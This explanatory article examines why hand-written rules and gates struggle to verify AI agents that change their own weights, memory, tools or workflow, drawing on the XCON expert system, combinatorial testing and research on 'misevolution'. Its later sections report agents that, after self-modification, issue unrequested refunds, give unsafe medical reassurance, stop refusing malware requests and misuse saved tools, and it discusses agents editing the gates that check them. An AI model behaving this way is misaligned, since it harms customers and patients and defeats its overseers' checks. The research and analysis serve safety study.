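# Limits of Rule-Based Verification for Self-Modifying AI Systems

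## What does it mean to verify a changing AI system by rules?

Rule-based verification means checking a computer system against conditions that people wrote down before the system ran. Engineers have long used it for railway signals, aircraft software and similar systems, where the program that passes the check is the same one that is later used. It is harder to apply to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions and software tools to carry them out. Some agents change themselves as they run, so the version in use in June may be slightly different from the one that passed its checks in March.

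Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent of this sort. It answers complaints, looks up orders and pays refunds. After each conversation that the customer rates well, the agent stores a summary in memory. When a new complaint arrives, it retrieves the most similar summaries and works from them. It also writes its own tools, such as a short script that looks up a parcel with the courier. The shop's only condition is that no refund payment above €200 may go out without an employee's approval.

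That condition is a *rule*, which is a condition written in advance that a program, an action or a proposed change must meet. A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules that a machine can check. The refund rule belongs in one because a program can read the amount and look for an approval code. "Treat customers fairly" would first have to be defined in terms a program can test. The *specification* is the precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and people check the system against it. The shop's specification might be that no customer receives more than €200 for any one order unless an employee has approved it. This is close to the rule but not identical, because three unapproved payments of €150 for the same order would each satisfy the rule but together break the specification.

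To apply the rule, the shop puts a *gate* between the agent and the payment system. A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects an action or a modification before it takes effect. It is *sound* if it never accepts anything that breaks the specification, and *complete* if it never rejects anything that meets it. The shop's gate is not sound, because it accepts the three payments of €150, and not complete, because it rejects a single payment of €250 that covers two orders at €125 each, which the specification allows. A gate can easily be made sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. The shop can get both properties by having the gate add up the payments for each order, but the gate is then sound only with respect to that specification. If the shop wants customers to receive exactly the money they are owed, the gate will still accept an undeserved refund of €90.

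A *runtime monitor* is a program that watches a system while it runs and raises an alarm or intervenes. The shop might have one that counts refunds and alerts an employee when there are fifty in an hour. A monitor that can block an action before it happens is also a gate, and large AI developers use both kinds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one system that checks its internal agents' actions in advance. In August 2026, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

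### When a check takes place

The shop can check its agent before deployment by replaying a few thousand old complaints and counting how often the agent breaks a rule, so no customer loses money during the test. But the result applies only to that version of the agent on those complaints, and any claim about other versions or other complaints is a prediction.

A rule-based verifier can also check each proposed change. When the agent writes a new script, a gate can hold it back until it passes a set of tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar check on the company's own software, in which an automated reviewer, itself a Claude model, reads every proposed change to the codebase before engineers merge it. Looking back at past incidents on its claude.ai service, Anthropic estimated that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. That is useful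 but far from sound, because about two thirds of those bugs would have passed. The reviewer also isn't rule-based, since its verdict comes from a neural network's reading of the code and nobody wrote down in advance the conditions it applies.

Finally, the shop can check each action at runtime, as the gate on payments does. This is the narrowest check, but its great advantage is that nobody has to predict what the agent will do, since the gate checks each payment before it goes through. However, it can't assess anything that doesn't show up in the action itself or in the gate's records.

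Verification also depends on which of two logical forms a requirement takes. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as "the agent never pays more than €200 for one order without approval". A finite record, such as the payment log, is enough to show a breach, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as "every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund". No finite record can show that the agent broke this requirement, because a customer who has waited ninety days may still get the money on the ninety-first. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, since a refund due within fourteen days is visibly late on day fifteen. An agent that does nothing meets the safety property perfectly, so a shop that checks only for safety may end up with an agent that never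 gives customers the refunds they are owed.

### The two meanings of "parameter"

The word "parameter" often causes confusion in discussions of what rules can cover, because it has two meanings. A programmer uses it for a named setting, such as the €200 limit, the number of old conversations the agent retrieves, or the list of systems it may log into. A machine-learning researcher usually means a weight, one of the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) uses the word in this second sense when it calls memory and tools "non-parametric".

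Rules work well for named settings. "The refund limit may not rise without a signature from the finance department" is easy to check, and everybody knows what it forbids because they know what the limit does. Rules about a model's weights are much harder to interpret. A large language model has billions of weights, and its behaviour comes from vast numbers of them acting together, so a single weight rarely has a meaning that a person could put into words. A machine could instantly check a rule that the weight at position 4,118,203 must stay below 0.02, but nobody could say which behaviour the rule excludes.

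A rule can still treat the weights as one block by requiring the weight file to match a digital fingerprint that engineers took on the day of approval. This check detects any change but doesn't show whether the change is harmless. Because learning changes the weights, the rule would also prevent the shop from letting the agent's network keep learning.

### What a system can change about itself

*Self-modification* is a change that a system makes to its own weights, memory, tools, workflow or code. Gao and colleagues have a compact notation for most of this. Leaving out the indices that they use for systems with several models, they write an agent system as Π = (Γ, ψ, C, W). Here Γ is the architecture, which fixes the order in which the steps run and how they hand over to one another. The language model is ψ, the context C contains the prompt and the memory, and W is the set of tools. As the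 system works on a task, it produces a trajectory τ (the record of what it observed and did) and receives feedback r. A self-evolving strategy is then a function f that turns the old system into a new one:

f(Π, τ, r) = Π′

Repeating the step gives a sequence of systems Π₀, Π₁, Π₂ and so on, and the designer looks for the f that maximizes the sum of a score U over all tasks.

A check before deployment covers Π₀, and whether its result still holds for Π₁ depends on what f changed. The objective consists only of a score. In the shop, U might be the average customer rating, a *proxy score* (a measurable stand-in for the quality people care about). Generous refunds raise ratings, and nothing in the objective favours the refund rule unless the designer builds the rule into U or puts a gate after f.

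Gao and colleagues count an update as self-evolution only if it comes from the agent's own experience and lasts, so an instruction that affects a single conversation does not qualify. They also require that the agent have some capacity to learn on its own initiative, but they grant that evolution with no human intervention is still an aspiration.

How much of the earlier checking survives depends on which part of the system changed.

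When the weights change, all earlier test results for the model's behaviour go out of date. Suppose the shop lets the agent retrain its network each week on its best-rated conversations. Any weight may influence any answer, so the results from the few thousand replayed complaints apply only to a network the shop no longer uses. Engineers also need to retune any monitor they had tuned to the old network's behaviour. The gate on payments is unaffected, because it checks the amount and the approval code in the same way whichever network produced them.

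A change in memory is easier to overlook because the weights stay the same and the fingerprint still matches. But in Gao and colleagues' notation, the agent's policy (its tendency to choose one action over another in a given situation) depends on both ψ and C, so new memories change the policy just as new weights do. Tests that the shop ran with an empty memory, or with last month's, are therefore out of date. If the agent stores a conversation in which a generous refund earned five stars, it will retrieve that conversation as an example to follow when later customers complain, and refunds may gradually rise without any one of them reaching the limit. Researchers have looked for this kind of drift in real agents.

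New tools are worse for the runtime gate, because they enlarge the set of possible actions. Suppose the agent writes a script that issues gift vouchers through the marketing system. Tests of the old tools remain valid, but the rulebook covers payments, and a €300 voucher isn't a payment. The rulebook's list of actions is now out of date, so any guarantee that relied on it no longer holds. The shop could make the gate reject every action that isn't on the list. That preserves soundness, but the gate would also reject the courier script until somebody approves it.

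A change to the workflow can invalidate tests of the whole system even when each part still passes its own tests. For example, an agent that used to check the order date, compute the refund and then pay might now run the date check and the payment in parallel to save time. Any check that relied on the old order of the steps is then out of date, as is any check that assumed a single copy of the agent if there are now two. If each copy keeps its own running total for the same order, both can pay €200.

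Code is the most serious case because it includes the programs around the model, and the gate may be one of them. An agent with permission to edit the gate, or the log the monitor reads, can invalidate every earlier check at once, including the runtime checks. Designers therefore try to keep the gate on a machine, or behind a permission, that the agent cannot change. The shop's guarantee about refunds depends on that separation at least as much as on the wording of the rule.

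### How far self-modification had gone by late 2026

The refund agent makes small changes to itself between conversations. At large AI laboratories, the changes are bigger and involve more people. A model writes much of the code that engineers use to build and train its successor. This self-modification is indirect, because the running model doesn't rewrite its own weights. The industry calls this process recursive self-improvement, but companies disagree about what the term covers (Associated Press, *What is recursive self-improvement?*, 2026). Some use it for any AI contribution to improving models, and others only for AI that does the whole job autonomously.

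Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80 percent by May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and later 75 percent, with human developers reviewing it.

Knowing who typed the code doesn't reliably show who decided what it should do. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a more direct measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the share of AI research and development that AI itself performs. IT之家 reported that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level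 prompt while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work and operated fully autonomously in none of it. Anthropic drew up a list of tasks from about 15,000 examples in its internal records, and Claude models then investigated how much of each task AI was doing and graded the level of automation. Because Claude models graded Claude's own share of the work, the 26 percent is probably best treated as a rough figure.

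Over about eleven weeks from mid-August 2026, METR, an outside nonprofit evaluator, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its guess that help from AI explained much of the gain. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Readers can't retrace most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

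Google DeepMind's account is less settled. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components were becoming automated with humans still involved. Yet on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts conflict less if the phrase is taken in its looser sense, since AI can help a great deal while people stay involved. It is harder to see how self-improvement could be a major factor in recent progress when the report found no significant acceleration.

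People still steered most changes in late 2026, so human reviewers are part of the gate, and the slowest part. Anthropic reports that human review became a new bottleneck as its staff and models produced more code. A laboratory in that position has a strong reason to automate more of the checking, with either other models or rulebooks, so it matters what rulebooks can do.

Rules can completely prevent some failures of a changing AI system, even if, as some claim, no set of rules can foresee them all. Results on undecidability, which concern questions that no program can answer correctly in every case, bear on that claim. Suppose a shop's AI agent can issue refunds, and a gate blocks any refund as large as €5,000. The gate works whether the agent attempts the refund because of a misleading memory, a faulty script or a persuasive customer, provided that all payments go through the gate and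 the agent can't edit it. It doesn't check vouchers or stop rude replies. The value of the rules depends on which failures they prevent and how many good actions they block.

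## Why do hand-written rules fall behind when many parts interact?

In the 1980s Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, relied on thousands of hand-written rules for an important part of its business. Customers could choose their own disk drives, cabinets and cables, so most of the systems Digital sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check that each order was complete and that its parts would fit together. From January 1980 a program did much of this work. John McDermott developed it at Carnegie Mellon University and called it R1, while Digital called it XCON. It was an *expert system*, a program that imitates a specialist by applying many if–then rules.

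These rules were instructions for building a configuration, whereas the rules in a gate check something that already exists. Both need much the same upkeep, because people write down in advance which parts may go together and have to correct the rules whenever the parts change.

### How XCON's rules affected one another

*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a program with 772 rules, a database of 420 components, and a working memory that held the customer's order, the configuration so far and the current subtask. Each rule had conditions and actions. In each cycle, the program compared the conditions of all the rules with the working memory, picked one rule whose conditions held, and "fired" it by carrying out its actions. These actions changed the working memory, so different rules could fire next. The program repeated the cycle until the configuration was complete. In a trial on 50 orders of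 about 90 components each, it needed an average of 1,056 firings per order.

The rules affected one another through this shared memory, where any rule could react to what any other had written. At a typical step, about three rules could come next, so a thousand steps would allow roughly 10⁴⁷⁷ sequences. Most of those could never arise with a real order, but nobody could have read through them all to find out which.

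In XCON, the conditions of several rules often held at once. According to McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, it frequently made no difference which one fired, but XCON relied heavily on a convention for special cases. If one rule matched all the data that another matched and more, the more specific rule took precedence. This lets an engineer add an exception without editing the general rule. But the general rule then stops firing in some cases even though its text hasn't changed, so its effect depends on which exceptions exist elsewhere.

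The rules' conditions also made them depend on one another. The University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System* reproduces a rule with fourteen conditions for putting a disk drive into a cabinet. Some describe the hardware, such as the type of drive. Others keep the rule from firing until other rules have finished. For example, one requires that every disk space in the Unibus cabinets, a different kind of cabinet, be filled first. Suppose Digital brings out a new Unibus cabinet with a disk space that no existing rule fills. The space stays empty, so the condition never holds and the old rule never fires for an order that includes the new cabinet. An engineer looking for the fault would find an unedited rule that still made sense as a statement about disk drives.

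*OPS-5 Rules*, a University of Texas at Austin teaching page on the language of XCON's rules, shows an invented rule in the same style. The rule is supposedly about power supplies, but the page points out how much of it concerns control, meaning which step comes next. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) gives a related reason why large systems of this kind are hard to maintain: their builders usually don't specify well what role each rule plays. A maintainer can read what a rule does, but it is much harder to tell which of its conditions express facts about hardware and which keep the rule from firing too early.

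### What it cost to keep up

The first version of XCON had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders correctly. Five months later it had about 750. McDermott was surprised to find that the program needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. Some of the growth came from correcting mistakes. When an expert spotted one, McDermott looked for the rule responsible and either changed its conditions or split it in two, so that the program could distinguish situations it had previously treated alike.

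Digital tested the program in late 1979 by having six experts examine its work on the 50 orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and concluded that the program was ready for regular use. Yet from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, bad input, and confusion by the person reporting. Wrong or missing rules would therefore have affected about one order in six. McDermott attributed the problems to the program having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders by the end of the trial.

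One complaint was about a feature that worked as intended. XCON added any component missing from an order, which was one of the main reasons for building it, but the factories preferred to assemble what they could and ask the customer about the rest. Checking XCON against its original specification would not have revealed this problem, because the specification was wrong for the factories.

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. They considered its performance satisfactory but found it increasingly difficult to change. Polit, writing at Digital a few years earlier, had judged in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

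Digital responded by starting to write XCON's successor in RIME, a new rule-based language, to make the system easier to maintain. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new system's potential while the work was still under way. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that the project also divided rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise, because the products had become too complex for one person to know. When McDermott's group rewrote the original program in 1980, the number of rules fell from about 750 to about 500, even though the new version could do more, but by September 1988 XCON had grown to 10,129 rules.

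Wright and colleagues instead described AT&T's telephone equipment in a language whose interpreter could detect many contradictions. They used the same descriptions to generate configurations and to check those that customers had drawn up by hand. To keep the checking fast, the language omitted "not" and a full version of "or". The team found the descriptions an improvement on if–then rules, and product experts could read them with a little help. Still, some of AT&T's products changed nearly as fast as Digital's, and the people who maintained the descriptions could not control when the changes came. Better notation makes each update easier, but somebody still has to notice that it is needed and write it.

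XCON was nevertheless a commercial success. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that it configured almost every Digital computer and saved the company $25 million a year, and Digital later put the savings at around $40 million. Some extensions were also easy. McDermott's group added about 100 rules to handle customers' special requirements, with almost no change to the existing ones. So a large body of hand-written rules can manage many interacting parts if the owner pays people to revise it constantly and can tolerate the mistakes they haven't found yet. Digital could tolerate such mistakes because a technician who found a cable missing could order another. Its engineers also knew when the company was launching a new disk drive, whereas an AI agent that writes its own tools may add a new one at any time without telling anyone.

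### How fast the combinations grow

Some simple counting shows how quickly interactions multiply. Suppose a system has n settings, each of which is either on or off. Each additional setting doubles the number of possible configurations, so there are

2ⁿ

of them. With 100 settings that is about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion configurations per second would need about 40 trillion years.

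An engineer might care only about combinations of a few settings at a time. The number of ways to choose t settings out of n is written C(n, t), and t on–off settings can take 2ᵗ combinations of values, which gives

C(n, t) × 2ᵗ

cases. For n = 100 and t = 3, there are (100 × 99 × 98) / 6 = 161,700 triples of settings. Each triple has eight combinations of values, from all three off to all three on, so there are 1,293,600 cases altogether.

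Rules can still work despite these numbers. A rule that forbids one combination of three settings applies to 2⁹⁷ configurations, because the other 97 settings can be anything. The shop's refund rule is even more general, since it covers every payment above €200 regardless of how the agent arrived at it. The number of combinations becomes a problem when the right answer depends on the combination, as it did with Digital's disks and cabinets, and people have to decide case by case. Nobody will write a million exceptions, so people write only the ones they think of or run into.

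### The case for testing small combinations

Engineers may not need to test every configuration to find the faults. If a fault appears whenever three settings have particular values, any test with that combination will reveal it, whatever the other 97 settings are. Each test fixes all 100 settings, so it covers one combination of values for each of the 161,700 triples of settings.

A *covering array* is a set of tests in which, for any t settings, every combination of their values appears at least once. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, co-written by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a 13-test array for ten on–off settings and t = 3. Testing every configuration would take 1,024 tests. In a larger example, a factory system with 20 controls of ten positions each has 10²⁰ configurations, but 180 tests can cover every combination of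 positions for any two controls.

A short argument shows that the tests remain few even for large systems. Choose the value of each of 100 settings by tossing a coin. A particular combination of three values then has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing in any one test, so N independent tests all miss it with probability (7/8)ᴺ. The expected number of missed combinations is

1,293,600 × (7/8)ᴺ

which drops below one at N = 106. If the average number missed is below one, at least one set of 106 tests must miss none, because the number missed is always a whole number. The same calculation for other values of t gives the following results.

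| Settings per combination (t) | Combinations of values, for 100 settings | Tests that are enough to cover them |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 19,800 | 35 |
| 3 | 1,293,600 | 106 |
| 4 | 62,739,600 | 279 |
| 5 | 2,409,200,640 | 681 |
| 6 | 76,291,353,600 | 1,592 |

These are upper limits, and good algorithms often produce sets with far fewer tests. For ten settings and t = 3, the coin-tossing argument gives a limit of 52 tests, but the published array has only 13. The limit also grows slowly as settings are added. For t = 3, going from 100 settings to 200 raises it only from 106 tests to 122.

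Whether testing small combinations of settings is enough depends on how many settings it takes to cause a failure. NIST researchers looked at 15 years of medical device recalls and found that a single factor caused 65 percent of the software faults and one or two factors caused 96 percent, as Kuhn (2024) recounts in *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?* In the rarest case, which involved four factors, a drug pump failed when it had administered a dose on demand, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. A tester could easily cover every pair of those conditions and never see the fault.

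Data from browsers, servers, databases and network software showed the same general pattern, although the share of faults with a single cause varied widely. In a web server, for example, single values caused about 40 percent of failures, and three factors or fewer accounted for almost 90 percent. Kuhn reports no failure that required more than six factors. This regularity, known as the *interaction rule*, is the best reason to doubt that the 2ⁿ count matters much in practice. If failures never involve more than six settings, 1,592 tests of a system with 100 on–off settings can find the same failures as testing all of the roughly 10³⁰ combinations.

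There is some evidence that the method helps working testers. LogiGear Magazine describes ten commercial projects in which one team chose its tests by hand and another used a tool that covered all pairs. The second team found every defect the first did, and in five projects it found more. Justin Hunter, whose company sells such a tool, made the comparison, so an independent repetition would be more convincing.

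However, the interaction rule is an observation about failures that people have found and explained, not a theorem. A malicious programmer could write software that fails only when twenty settings have particular values, and a six-way covering array would probably miss the failure. I expect the rule to hold for ordinary programs largely because few programmers put ten conditions into one decision.

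A neural network learns its behaviour in training, so there is no such reason to expect its failures to depend on at most six factors.

### Why the method doesn't extend to weights

This method works well for the named settings around an AI agent, but not for its weights. The shop could list settings such as its refund limit, the number of old conversations the agent retrieves and the available tools, then build a covering array over them.

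Weights are continuous, and even a computer that stores each one in 16 bits allows it 65,536 possible values. Testing every combination of values would take about 4.3 billion tests for two weights and 281 trillion for three. An engineer could group the values into a few ranges, but this works only if all the values in a range lead to the same behaviour, and nobody knows how to choose such ranges.

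The tests would also examine the wrong networks. Each row of a covering array over weights would be a different network with an arbitrary mix of values, and almost all of these networks would produce nonsense. The shop wants to know about the network that training produced and those that further training is likely to produce.

The larger difficulty is that the method relies on most settings being irrelevant to any given fault. The drug pump's failure depended on the battery and the date, but not on many other settings. In a neural network, a single answer depends on a huge number of weights acting together, so it may be impossible to trace a fault to a small group of them. An update can change many weights at once, and fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

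Self-modification adds new factors as well as changing the values of existing ones. Suppose the shop's tests cover every three-way combination of 100 settings when the agent writes its gift-voucher script. The script acts as a 101st on/off setting and adds 39,600 three-way cases. A few extra tests could cover them all, but somebody has to know that the script exists and add a column for it, because a covering array only covers combinations of the factors listed in it.

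### Covering the inputs instead

Aviation engineers usually test critical software by its structure. Among other things, their tests must show that each condition in each decision can independently change the outcome. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, updated in June 2026, explains that this standard suits neural networks badly because their behaviour comes from connections learned from large volumes of data, and the code contains little of the logic. Researchers have tried measuring how many of a network's neurons the tests activate, but NIST considers it far from clear that this has much to do with safety. It calls testing such systems an unsolved problem.

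NIST proposes measuring the situations in which engineers have tested the network, rather than examining its internals. For a self-driving car, those situations might vary by rain, light, road markings and pedestrians. NIST cites a fatal crash that involved a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Millions of miles of ordinary driving might not include that combination, and counting the miles would not show that it was missing.

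Four on–off factors form six pairs, each with four combinations of values, for a total of 24 two-way combinations. Kuhn gives a set of four tests that contains 19 of them, a coverage of 79 percent. An engineer should look for faults in the five combinations the tests miss.

Kuhn also describes an experiment with software that detects aeroplanes in satellite photographs. The researchers had 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. They described each image by 12 features and divided each feature into three ranges, which makes 594 possible two-way combinations. A model trained on the larger, southern set did worse on the northern images, but a model trained on the northern set did no worse on the southern ones. A possible explanation is that the northern set, though smaller, contained more of the combinations. About 12 percent of the combinations in the northern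 images never occurred in the southern set, while only 2 percent of those in the southern images were missing from the northern set. This is a single pair of datasets, and Kuhn says that the link between missing combinations and accuracy needs much more study.

Other researchers have applied combinatorial testing to driving. NIST quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück, Li, Tao and Wotawa, in which tests covering three-way combinations found every type of fault in the study, while random testing and a search-based method did not do so in all experiments. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* describes training material and a tool for measuring dataset coverage that NIST is developing with Virginia Tech. The claims are fairly modest. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, write that concepts from combinatorial testing "can add confidence".

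A big practical advantage of the tests is that they can be reused when an agent's weights change. The old results go out of date, but the shop can run the same few hundred test complaints on the new network overnight, without having to understand what the update did.

But people still have to choose the factors. The shop might pick the value of the order, the delay, the country and whether the customer has complained before. A complaint is free text, however, and a phrase that fits none of these categories may mislead the agent. The agent can also answer two complaints in the same category differently, so one successful test doesn't clear the whole category, as it might for a conventional program that treats them identically. The agent's memory is also part of its input, so each conversation it stores changes the situations the network will face next, and with them the conditions that tests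 need to cover. Kuhn lists learning and dynamic change among the questions that remain open.

### When the parts work and the whole does not

A system can fail even when none of its parts is faulty. *Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of the whole that no rule about a single part describes. Telephone engineers have long dealt with an ordinary version of it, the *feature-interaction problem*, in which two services that each work correctly on their own conflict when customers use them together.

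Call waiting and call forwarding on busy can each pass all their own tests but conflict when a subscriber has both. If someone calls while the line is busy, call waiting keeps the new caller on the line and plays a tone so the subscriber can switch to them, while call forwarding sends the new caller to another number. The exchange can't do both, and neither service's specification defines which takes priority.

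Two people's services can also conflict. Anna has blocked calls from her telephone to an expensive number. Ben has set his telephone to forward all calls to that same number. Anna rings Ben, and the exchange connects her to the number she blocked. Her blocking service checked the number she dialled, which was Ben's, and Ben's forwarding service did what he had asked. Whether this is a failure depends on whether Anna wanted to stop her telephone from dialling the number or from reaching it, a difference she probably never had to think about before.

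Testing every pair of services would produce both situations, since each involves only two services, but the tests would not necessarily reveal that anything was wrong. Somebody has to decide which service takes priority in the first case and what blocking means in the second. Fifty services form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and although a small set of tests can cover them, people still need to judge the results. XCON settled some conflicts automatically by preferring the more specific rule, but this would not help with call waiting and forwarding, because neither is a special case of the other.

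The shop's agent could create the same problem. Suppose it writes one routine that sends a replacement when the courier reports a parcel lost, and a month later another that refunds any order more than two weeks late. Each routine is reasonable and passes its tests. But a lost parcel is usually late as well, so a customer who ordered a €120 coat receives both a replacement and a €120 refund. The gate allows this because no payment exceeds €200. The hundredth routine can conflict with any of the 99 before it, and unlike the telephone company, the shop may not know that routine exists.

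A rule can still prevent this loss if it applies to the whole instead of to a part. The gate could add up everything the shop gives a customer for one order, including goods and vouchers, and require approval when the total exceeds €200. This rule works for any pair of routines, including those the agent hasn't written yet, because it doesn't mention routines. But somebody must first decide that the total value per order is what matters, and connect the gate to every system through which value can leave the shop.

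## What has gone wrong when AI agents changed themselves?

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a customer-service agent much like the shop's and found that it learned to hand out refunds. They also tested other agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. They call self-modification that leads to unintended and harmful results *misevolution*. In most of their experiments, nobody attacked the agent or gave it harmful material to learn from.

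Researchers found most of these failures by running the same tests before and after a change. To catch them this way, an owner would have to know which test to repeat. A rule might have stopped some of the failures without any test.

### Retraining the weights

Absolute-Zero is a training method in which a language model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. A computer runs the code to check the answers, so people don't have to supply examples. Shao and colleagues compared the safety of four Qwen2.5 models, two of them specialised in code, before and after this training.

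All four models did worse on every safety benchmark. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, their rates of safe answers started between 64.0 and 70.5 percent and fell by 4.5 to 7.8 points. The two coding models changed most on requests for malicious software. One model's refusal rate on these fell from 31.3 to 0.6 percent, and the other's fell from 32.5 to 5.0 percent. Their mathematics scores rose sharply, in one case from 54.0 to 72.6 percent. A gate that checked only such proxy scores would have approved the new weights.

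A rule about the training data wouldn't have helped any more than one about individual weights. Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions from one model's training and found ordinary coding tasks with no explicitly harmful content. They then *fine-tuned* the original model (trained it further) on the correct solutions alone. Its rate of safe answers fell from 70.5 percent to 52.25 percent, lower than the 63.5 percent measured after Absolute-Zero training.

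Shao and colleagues suspect that the pressure to do well at a task overwrites a model's safety training, which developers usually add late and which may be shallow. Qi and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode safety training, and here it happened when the model produced the data itself. The comparison of training methods covers only one model, and Shao and colleagues call it preliminary.

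Repeating a safety test would have caught the decline, provided each version was compared with the original. When the researchers trained two of the models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps, safety fell gradually. A gate that compared each version only with the one before might have accepted every small loss, a problem that researchers have also studied formally.

The test also has to be large. The smallest fall on HarmBench was 18 requests out of 400, which an owner could easily attribute to chance. On SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 prompts, the same model gave about 1,300 more unsafe answers than before.

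Hand-written rules did help to measure a similar change in SEAgent, which operates a computer's desktop and retrains itself on increasingly difficult practice tasks. According to the benchmark's automatic checks, its rate of unsafe completions on 140 test tasks rose from 39.5 to 55.3 percent. The original agent refused to edit a horrific picture into a video to startle viewers, but the retrained one complied. It also stopped avoiding phishing websites. The people who wrote the checks knew where each trap was because they had set it, but an owner who sends an agent onto the open web doesn't have that information.

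### Adding memories

SE-Agent is a coding agent that learns by storing summaries of what worked, without changing its weights. Shao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B and let it work on 50 programming problems for three rounds, which raised the share it solved from 46 to 60 percent. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious software. It refused 99.4 percent without the stored summaries and 54.4 percent with them. The share of requests it carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

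A filter for dangerous content would probably have passed the summaries because they were about software engineering, and the weight file would still have matched its fingerprint. A rule against writing malicious software would be hard to automate because legitimate programs also delete files and contact remote servers. Rerunning the 160 requests would have revealed the problem immediately, but someone would have had to think of testing refusals after the agent had only collected notes on fixing bugs.

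However, the second prompt also encouraged the agent to learn from past successes, and this instruction may explain some of the change.

In another experiment, closer to commercial use, researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent saw three past successes and three past failures, then answered a new request. When one customer asked what the exchange policy was, the agent issued a refund because refunds had earned high ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and advised them to breathe deeply, because earlier patients had given low ratings when the agent sent them to hospital.

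None of the seven models gave an unsafe answer without memories, but with them, an average of 71.8 percent of answers were unsafe. In one run, GPT-5 gave 14 unsafe answers out of 40, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 39. Customer service was the worst area, with 63 unsafe answers out of 70 across the seven models, compared with 22 out of 70 in finance. The researchers think a needless refund does not trigger a model's safety training the way obvious danger or illegality does.

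On its first day, the shop could have written a rule against giving refunds that customers hadn't asked for. If customers make their requests through a form, a gate can check for a request regardless of what the agent remembers. Blocking unreasonable requests is harder, because somebody has to define "unreasonable". In medicine, a rule could send everyone with a gunshot wound to hospital, but nobody can list every way that patients might describe every emergency.

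Shao and colleagues wrote those memories by hand, so they also let an agent collect its own. It served simulated customers for 100 rounds and took a ten-question test after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund in the preceding ten rounds and received a high rating for it. A single conversation can therefore invalidate an earlier test result, and a shop that tested once a week might pay out needless refunds for days before it noticed.

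### Writing and borrowing tools

An agent that writes its own tools can store a mistake and repeat it later. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent did something harmless, such as extracting files from an archive, and could save its program as a tool. The second task was similar but riskier; for example, the new archive might contain a file whose name would place it in a system folder.

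Across eight models, an average of 65.5 percent of the second tasks ended unsafely. The paper's introduction puts the figure at over 76 percent, but only the worst model, GPT-4o, reached 76 percent. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 56 percent. About half of the failures came from a flaw in the saved tool. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check.

The researchers took the 25 weaknesses from an existing collection, so all of them were already documented. Scanning software could probably have caught many of the flawed tools when the agents saved them, but it would have approved the sound tools that agents later misused. One agent wrote a program that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. The program would have passed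 any test on customer records. A gate would have to check the tool again for each new kind of data, and somebody would have to specify which details are identifying in each.

Agents also adopt tools that other people wrote. Shao and colleagues made 371 dangerous versions of eight popular GitHub projects by hiding malicious code in them, and asked six models to turn these versions into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.28 percent of the time. This probably makes the models look worse than they are, because the researchers told them to rely mainly on each project's description and use the code only for reference. When the researchers also asked for a safety assessment, the same model refused 69.0 percent of the time.

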